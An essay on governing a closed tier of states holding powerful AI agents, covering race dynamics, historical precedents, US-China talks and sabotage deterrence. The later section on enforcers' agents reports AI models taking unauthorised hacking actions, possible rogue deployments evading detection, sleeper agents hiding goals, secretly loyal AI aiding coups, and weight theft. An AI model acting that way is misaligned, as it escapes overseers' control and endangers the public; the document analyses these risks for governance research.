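Hidden progress makes a slower pace harder to maintain, because a firm gains more by speeding up if it can build a large lead before its rival finds out. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have powerful models that outsiders can't use. The earlier result that ignorance is safest differs because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response helps keep both slow. Members of a permanent tier would watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits them better.

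The gap between members also matters. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind usually waits to catch up before using a risky technology. It uses the technology earlier if it is very hostile to the leader and not far behind. The United States and China could fit that description.

Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. Two holders might each wait for the other to try a new kind of agent. This seems less likely if the first successful agent brings a lasting military advantage.

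### Secret projects outside it

An excluded state that still wants an agent has a reason to hide its work. South Africa began developing nuclear weapons in 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious because South Africa would not allow inspections of its reactors, and stopped exporting nuclear fuel there. But according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, other governments did not realise how far the programme had got. South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed, and its rivals did not start a race because they did not know they had a competitor.

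South Africa's programme was slow and set off no race, which is somewhat reassuring, but it still produced six weapons that the rules were supposed to prevent. An excluded state with a hidden agent could be more dangerous, because the agent might escape by accident and nobody outside would be ready for it. A secret developer is also likely to have less computing power. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that a state in that position may be less willing to accept the delays and costs of safety if it faces serious threats. They conclude that a regime which reduces access without cutting it off can do more harm than good. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simple race game also tended to neglect safety when they fell behind.

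Those who hold a restricted technology can hurry too, if they suspect that a rival has a secret project. The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war.

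The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when it thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Members of an enforcer tier could also overestimate a hidden rival. Their job would be to look for secret projects, so they would probably hear many false alarms.

### Why likely winners prefer a closed club

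Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to explain when states and firms will support restraint. Rawls's idea is that people choose fairer rules when they don't know which position they will occupy. A state that can't tell whether it will win the AI race has a reason to support rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it may want weaker rules, or rules that keep others out.

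A state can move from supporting a rule that slows everyone to supporting a closed tier without changing its view of how dangerous AI is. Suppose, using made-up figures, that three states are racing, winning is worth 90, losing is worth nothing, and a common rule that slows everyone is worth 40 to each. A state with a one-in-three chance of winning values the race at 30, so it prefers the common rule. If it comes to believe that its chance is 60%, the race is worth 54, more than the common rule. If shutting out a rival would raise that chance to 75%, a closed race would be worth 67.5.

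If this is right, a common rule is easiest to agree on before anyone has a clear lead, and outsiders have reason to be suspicious when leaders propose to close the tier. The argument is plausible, but Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager present it as an analogy and do not test it.

Recent events could support either reading. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics thought government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. These firms are far ahead of most of the world but close to each other, so they have reasons to want limits both on themselves and on everyone else. Their motives would be easier to judge from a detailed proposal, which would show whether the rule slowed the leaders or only kept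 newcomers out.

### Whether holders would use the time for safety

A closed tier slows the race most if it takes effect before developers can rush to qualify and if it excludes competitors who were close behind the leaders. Excluding a country that was years behind would make little difference to the leaders' pace. The regime also needs to leave those it excludes with too little hardware to catch up in secret.

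Even then, the holders might use the time to build stronger agents. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster.

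Safety work can even encourage laboratories to go faster. In one version of Gan's model, all three laboratories must raise the share of their computing used for safety from 5% to 25%. They respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but the faster research offsets some of the benefit of the extra safety work.

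A lot depends on whether the reward for taking risks eventually shrinks. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another warhead was worth little to either, which made it easier to limit their arsenals. Something similar could happen with AI if researchers learned to make one class of agent safe and stronger agents offered little more. The holders could then stop there, and keeping everyone else out might be enough.

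If holders always find stronger agents worth the risk, closing the tier delays a catastrophe without preventing it. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of causing one every year. Two holders would have a 55% chance of causing at least one within 20 years, while five would reach the same figure in eight. The 12-year delay is valuable only if somebody uses it to reduce the 2% annual risk.

The holders' duty to stop rogue agents also gives them a reason to keep improving their own. Training a given AI gets cheaper every year, so secret projects would gradually catch up if the holders stopped. The holders could still move much more slowly than in a race, since they would have to stay ahead of small secret projects, not each other. But each holder would have to trust that the others were slowing down too.

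## Whether rival great powers can hold agents jointly

The United States and China are the most likely members of an enforcer tier, and they distrust each other. Joint control of AI agents by two or more powers, called a condominium, could mean separate arsenals under agreed limits, shared enforcement against everyone else, or a single pooled project.

### Three ways to share

With separate arsenals, each power keeps its own agents and accepts limits on them, as naval powers accepted ratios for battleships in the treaties of the 1920s. A treaty might cap the computing power each side uses for its agents, or forbid agents above a certain strength. Such limits last while both sides think that unrestricted competition would be worse and that they could respond in time if the other cheated. They fail when one side believes it is falling behind, or that it can pull ahead before the other notices.

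Shared enforcement requires less cooperation than holding agents jointly. The powers agree only to stop third parties from building agents, and may keep competing with each other. They cooperate because they all fear newcomers. The arrangement weakens when one of them values a third country's friendship more than it fears that country's agents.

In a pooled project, a joint body owns the only powerful agents, so neither power has its own to race with. The partners have to agree on who gives the agents orders, and each has to trust the other not to copy the agents. Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China lead enforcement together, but of a ban that applies to both countries.

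The Concert of Europe is a rough precedent for separate forces under mutual restraint, the making of the NPT for shared enforcement, and the Baruch Plan for a pooled project.

### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to meet regularly to discuss threats to the peace. They let France join in 1818. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. It had no staff and put no limits on its members' armies. Members expected one another to consult before moving a border, and they often settled the affairs of smaller states without asking those states.

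The Concert of Europe was most effective at restraining conquest by its own members. No two of its five members fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France entered the Crimean War against Russia. When the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, France had a good chance to take the country or put a French prince on its throne. The five powers met in London and recognised Belgium as an independent, neutral state. French troops marched in to drive out a Dutch army in 1831, then went home under British pressure.

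The members soon disagreed about what they were enforcing. In 1820, Russia, Austria and Prussia claimed a right to put down revolutions in other countries, arguing that revolutions spread. Britain replied that it had joined an alliance against French aggression and did not want to police other countries' governments. Austria crushed a revolt in Naples in 1821, France crushed one in Spain in 1823, and the regular congresses stopped.

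The powers still held occasional conferences, but the revolutions of 1848 drove out some of the statesmen who had made the system work, including Metternich of Austria. In the Crimean War, Austria put pressure on Russia, which had helped it defeat a Hungarian revolt five years earlier. After that, Russia had little interest in protecting Austria's position. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, and no other great power stepped in to help either.

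The United States and China might agree to destroy rogue agents but split over which agents are rogue, a question much like the one in 1820. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China views AI's risks partly as risks to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. If an agent helped Chinese dissidents evade censorship, Beijing might therefore call it rogue and ask Washington to help shut it down.

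The Concert also had advantages that a two-member tier would lack. Several members could combine against one that became too ambitious, and armies grew slowly and visibly. Historians still debate how much of the peace came from consultation and how much from exhaustion after two decades of war.

### How the superpowers worked together on the NPT

In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to a disarmament conference in Geneva, although they were rivals almost everywhere else. To make this possible, Washington had dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

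In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) explain the regime as collusion between rival superpowers. Their theory combines two familiar accounts of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. In one, the superpowers run a cartel and force other states to go without the bomb. In the other, most states give it up willingly in return for benefits. Coe and Vaynman argue that some states will comply only under coercion, but the superpowers have the means to coerce only a few, so most others have to comply willingly.

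Collusion matters because coercing an ally hurts the state that does it. If the United States alone had kept its allies from getting the bomb, the Soviet Union could have armed its own allies and gained an advantage. Each superpower therefore needed the other to enforce the rules too. Both had also seen that the bomb could disrupt an alliance, since France and China had each built one while breaking away from their superpower's leadership.

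Coe and Vaynman find support for the theory in the negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

The superpowers also cooperated in practice. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American intelligence confirmed this, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it called off the test. South Africa still went on to build nuclear weapons in secret.

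At other times they put their rivalry first. In 1963, President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb the next year. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and eased its pressure over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the US still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being."

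Scholars also disagree about why rivals collude. Maddux (2017) reports in *Article Review Forum 68* that the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks Coe and Vaynman overlook the wider Cold War. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and, like Boudreaux and colleagues, to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability, which forced them to accept the status quo. If Nuti is right, rivals will police third parties together only after each has given up hope of defeating the other, and neither the United States nor China has clearly done so in AI.

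A joint US-Chinese regime would require each country to restrain its own side. The United States would have to deny powerful agents to allies such as Britain and Japan, and China would have to stop its companies from publishing models that anyone could turn into such agents. Excluded countries would watch whether both did this, because a state is more willing to go without a weapon if it expects the great powers to keep it from its neighbours too.

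The NPT suggests that shared enforcement can come before limits on the holders. The superpowers signed the treaty in 1968 but did not agree to limit their own long-range missiles until 1972. Each already had so many warheads that a small arsenal elsewhere could not overturn the balance between them. But the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the system that superpower cooperation once supported.

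### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the new UN Atomic Energy Commission with the American plan for an international authority that would hold a nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union objected to the plan's veto rules and the order of its steps.

Baruch wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, and insisted that no country be able to escape it with a veto in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered at the UN, so it saw the veto as essential protection. Without it, a majority led by the United States could decide whether the Soviet Union had cheated and what to do about it. But if the veto stayed, nobody could punish a great power, and the rules would bind only weaker states.

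The dispute over the order of steps was about who would be exposed first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs in stages as the system of control came into operation, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had bombs and the Soviet Union would have had none. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, and only then working out the controls. Had that plan collapsed before controls were in place, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

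The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any terms. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A pooled AI project would face both disputes. If the United States and China could each veto action against themselves, the project's agents could police only everyone else, which would amount to shared enforcement. Without vetoes, each would give an outside body the means to coerce it. The two countries would also struggle to agree on the order of steps, because the one with the better models would lose its lead by handing them over. It would first want proof that the other had handed over everything, including models that no outsider had seen.

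The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on which Baruch built, proposed that the international authority guard against seizure by spreading its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own to take over. A pooled AI project could spread its data centres in the same way, but a partner could secretly copy the model and run it on hidden machines, and the others might not find out until too late.

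### When a small lead could be decisive

The value of a lead depends on how fast agents improve. Suppose one holder is three months ahead of its rival. If agents' ability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, the leader's agents are about 19% better. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as good. A rival that could tolerate a 19% gap might respond to an eightfold one by acting before the leader finished training its next model.

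Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss how such a lead might affect the nuclear balance. A superintelligence might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would then lose its ability to retaliate, which now protects it from attack. If it expected this, it might prefer to fight before the new model was ready.

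Some experts doubt that AI could bring such an advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that these methods would be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But a government in a crisis may act on a fear that turns out to be unjustified.

AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Internal deployment adds to the uncertainty, because a rival can't judge a model it doesn't know about.

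AI might also make agreements easier to keep, for example by helping to monitor them. For separate arsenals, a lot depends on whether nuclear retaliation remains credible, because a holder that can credibly retaliate can fall behind for a while without risking conquest. Without that deterrent, even a short delay could be fatal, and promises about the next model would not be very reassuring.

### Deterrence by sabotage

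*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive. Since every state can expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeds, none should gain by trying.

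A rival would have good reason to intervene in a state's superintelligence project, because that state could dominate the others if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. The rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, and then attack openly through computer networks. If all that failed, it could bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks and his coauthors describe MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist and say they are not advocating attacks. They want governments to make it more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. They contrast it with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence or to have one party use advanced AI to disable everyone else's chips. An enforcer acting alone might try something similar, but under MAIM its rivals would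 probably sabotage it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM's threats will slow development without escalation only if the main parties share some basic beliefs. A government that sees superintelligence as an ordinary product might not realise that its rival considers the next training run a reason to attack.

The threat also needs a clear trigger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. A rival would have to notice when a project crossed that line, but a model can improve gradually without any change visible from outside the building. Enforcers would also have an excuse to cross it, because an agent that hunts rogue agents has to be good at hacking.

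Bas and Coe's model of nuclear proliferation suggests how such watching can go wrong. In it, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme but can't see its progress clearly. Without a deal, the watcher waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it waits too long and is surprised by the bomb, or starts a war over a programme that wasn't as close as it looked. With AI, the watcher might have weeks to decide and even less information.

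*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model, but open enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. This is especially awkward for an enforcer tier, whose agents are supposed to be excellent at defending computers. If they protected their own data centres well, rivals could only threaten to bomb them, and bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Most past sabotage on that scale took place during wars.

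Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stop short of rejecting deterrence, because a race without it could also escalate. MAIM's best feature is that it requires no treaty or trust. But it doesn't specify how strong each side's agents may become before an improvement counts as a bid for dominance, so two holders who wanted to avoid mistaken attacks would still have to negotiate limits.

### The case for mutual restraint

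Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether restraint is rational depends on what each side would get by racing while the other holds back.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare the situation to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. In the table, "holding back" means not building agents above an agreed strength. Each cell shows made-up payoffs, with the American one first and the Chinese one second.

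| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, because it gets 10 instead of 8. If China races, the United States does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 0. The same is true for China, so the outcome is stable if both hold back or if both race. With these values, each country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will.

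Countries can show restraint more easily when the danger is greater. If the risk of losing control reduces the value of racing alone from 8 to 5 and the value of a two-way race from 4 to 1, each country needs to be only about 17% confident that the other will show restraint too. This is the most hopeful part of the argument, because evidence that AI is dangerous could make up for a lack of trust.

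But if racing alone is worth 14, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. An agreement can survive only if cheats expect to be caught. Suppose a country that catches the other cheating in time also starts racing, so both get 4. Cheating is then worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of being caught in time is above 40%. If a lead is nearly decisive, so that racing alone is worth 50, the chance has to be above 87%.

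Arguments about restraint therefore soon turn into arguments about inspection. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also restrained.

An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. This is a good argument for a tier with two equal members. However, models by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that a close race is also when cutting corners is most tempting. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it in second place permanently. He therefore thinks Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions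 to get a deal that binds both countries.

### The view that Beijing would cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it. In their view, American companies would mostly obey the limits because US courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if the United States slowed down while China kept going.

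They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance with the limits. The same model can write a legal brief, help with a phishing campaign and assist with protein design, and an inspector checking an inventory would see no difference between these uses. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as evidence that authoritarian governments cheat and democracies are slow to respond.

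This argument is a serious problem for separate arsenals under agreed limits, because a hidden violation could decide the contest. It is a smaller problem for shared enforcement. The United States didn't trust the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still helped keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons because they wanted the same result for their own reasons. China would similarly have its own reasons to stop a terrorist group or a hostile neighbour from building a powerful agent.

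Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, cloud access, software and talent. They admit that current controls leak badly, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs will last five to ten years. After that, China could have agents as powerful as America's, with no agreement on their use. The policy could still be right if a lead that long proved decisive, but then China would also have the strongest reason to sabotage American projects.

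### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk, but they have not agreed to limit their AI or to enforce anything together. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and endorsed "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington meant a package of practical deals by the term, while Beijing meant a doctrine.

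Xi visited Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "AI".

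An incident channel could help an enforcer tier. If a rogue agent running on American servers attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might take this for an American attack unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened and what it was doing to stop the agent. But Berkowitz notes that the two sides have not specified which incidents would count or what they would have to tell each other. A government might also hesitate to report an accident if the report would reveal a secret model.

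On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel. They also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Rivals can share such methods without limiting their own AI. Hatz mentions a similar idea, "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

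Lonergan argues that these measures are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that reduced the risk of an accident or misunderstanding leading to war. American experts are divided over whether to seek more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disagrees with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the talks to aim for some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's.

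Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)). In 2024, the two countries had made a narrower commitment to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

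The agreement's effect on an enforcer tier depends on what "involved" means. If a person has to approve each action, neither country's military could use an agent to stop an attack that takes only minutes. If a person only has to approve the rules beforehand, the agreement would allow almost any agent an enforcer might want.

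## Dangers from the agents that enforcers keep

Even if the enforcers never fought each other, their agents could cause the kind of disaster the regime exists to prevent. An agent might escape its enforcer's control, or a thief might copy it. The people in charge of it might also use it to dominate other countries or seize power in their own.

### Losing control of an agent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

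Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed, and very unlikely to have severe harmful tendencies that affect most of their behaviour and that testers have missed. It also relies on monitoring and other safeguards. But if a model did have such hidden tendencies, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February.

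In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If nobody can be sure of a model's goals or of catching its misbehaviour, the main reassurance left is that it can't yet do much harm in secret.

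The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing.

An enforcer could not rely for long on its agents' limited capability, which is METR's main reason for reassurance. The agents would have to be strong and stealthy enough to beat a rogue agent, and the better they were at this, the less that reassurance would apply to them.

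That reason may already be weakening. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and in August it judged that AI had not reached that point. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewing Anthropic's previous report in May, METR (2026) had accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate.

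METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

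### Accidents that have already happened

In four cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which took place in January, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

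The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as an enforcer's agents probably would. An enforcer would also tell its agents which systems they could attack, and it could make a similar mistake. A seven-month delay in finding a break-in would be far more dangerous if the agent were strong enough to spread during that time.

The mistake only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes them partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It mentions a separate British government test in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

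Holders have an interest in describing their own accidents mildly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. Calvin objects that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a statement it later withdrew. He also objects that Anthropic dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better, but defended the change as necessary flexibility.

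### Theft of the model

Whether an agent copies itself out of a data centre or a spy steals it, the model's weights end up on a computer that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic therefore lists the security of model weights among the measures that can block harmful actions by its own models.

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A developer at the fifth could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers thought that stopping such attackers would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it focused on attackers other than states. Developers may have improved considerably since then, but they keep many details private because a full account would help thieves,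 so excluded parties can't easily judge whether an enforcer could stop a determined state from stealing its agents.

One defence is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows theft because a model's file is so large. A thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 33 minutes to steal a two-terabyte model. At a megabyte per second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the guards more time to notice. But spies often stay undetected for months, as in Mandiant's cases, so even a severe limit works only if somebody is watching the traffic.

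A two-tier regime would make stealing agents more attractive. An excluded state that steals one avoids most of the cost of developing it (B in the earlier calculation of whether to join) and greatly improves its chance of success (q). It also gets an agent designed to fight other agents. A theft from one badly guarded holder could therefore undo the restrictions that all the others had kept.

### How AI could help someone seize power

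Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how advanced AI could remove this check.

The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace people with systems that obey one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival replaces its soldiers with robots. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear rule for when the two conflict. The head of state later gives an illegal order that helps a coup, and some of the robots carry it out, where human soldiers might have refused.

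A leader could also hide an AI system's loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might replace its engineers with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, and the company could eventually sell a loyal system to the armed forces. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act, but these experiments don't show that a loyalty would survive several generations of training and a military's own tests.

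Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could use it to design weapons, hack into military robots or find weaknesses in the constitution. They might not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

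An enforcer tier would make this exclusive access official policy. The security argument for denying agents to other countries could also be used to deny them to a parliament, a court or most of the government. The hacking skill that lets an agent disable a rogue agent would also help it take over an army's robots.

Forethought was writing in April 2025 about AI far more capable than any that existed then, and the first two methods also require governments or armies to rely on it widely. Their leaders would have reasons to be careful, including the risk that the AI would betray them, but they might be careless anyway. Forethought warns that a coup might succeed using AI that hides its own harmful goals and later takes power for itself. A leader who had replaced most of the staff with AI would have fewer people left to notice those goals.

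Enforcers could also dominate other countries without a coup at home. An elected government might call a rival country's legitimate research a rogue project and use its own agents to shut that research down. Forethought thinks a small group that seized power in the leading AI country might be able to extend its control to the rest of the world.

### What the number of holders changes

The risk of accidents grows with the number of holders. If each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any given year, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. With a 1% yearly risk per holder, the chance of at least one disaster over 20 years is 63% for five holders (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 33% for two (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The table gives the 20-year chance for other values.

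| Holders | 0.1% yearly risk each | 1% yearly risk each | 5% yearly risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Two | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| Five | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Ten | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Each holder's yearly risk matters more than the number of holders. Five holders at 0.1% each carry about half the total risk of one at 1%. But nobody knows which column is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. The 1% is therefore an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

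It is also a strong assumption that the holders' risks are independent. Holders may use similar training methods, the same chips and the same outside contractors. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by one partner, and a contractor that served several holders could expose all of them to the same mistake. If half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a cause that would affect all holders at once, the 20-year chance of a disaster falls from 63% to 45% for five holders, and from 33% to 26% for two. If the entire risk is shared, the chance is 18% however many holders there are.

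The formula counts five simultaneous failures as one disaster, which makes shared risks look safer than they are. Enforcers are supposed to contain each other's accidents as well as everyone else's. If two enforcers each had an independent 1% annual risk of failure, both would fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. With a fully shared risk, both would fail once a century, and neither could rescue the other.

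The yearly risk could also rise as agents got stronger or holders raced each other, or fall if researchers learned to control the agents. A small accident might prompt every holder to take more care, but after a large one it might be too late to do so.

### Fewer accidents or less domination

When fewer parties hold powerful agents, accidents and theft are less likely, but fewer parties can resist a holder that abuses its power. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project develops the most advanced AI, though still serious if several do. It recommends sharing powerful capabilities among independent parties and avoiding a single central project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks.

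The best number of holders depends on how dangerous the agents are. Suppose the chance that somebody uses agents to seize or impose power within 20 years is 40% with one holder, 15% with two and 5% with five. The next table combines these made-up figures with independent accident risks.

| Holders | Chance of either disaster, 0.1% yearly accident risk | Chance of either disaster, 1% yearly accident risk |
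|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 51% |
| Two | 18% | 43% |
| Five | 14% | 65% |

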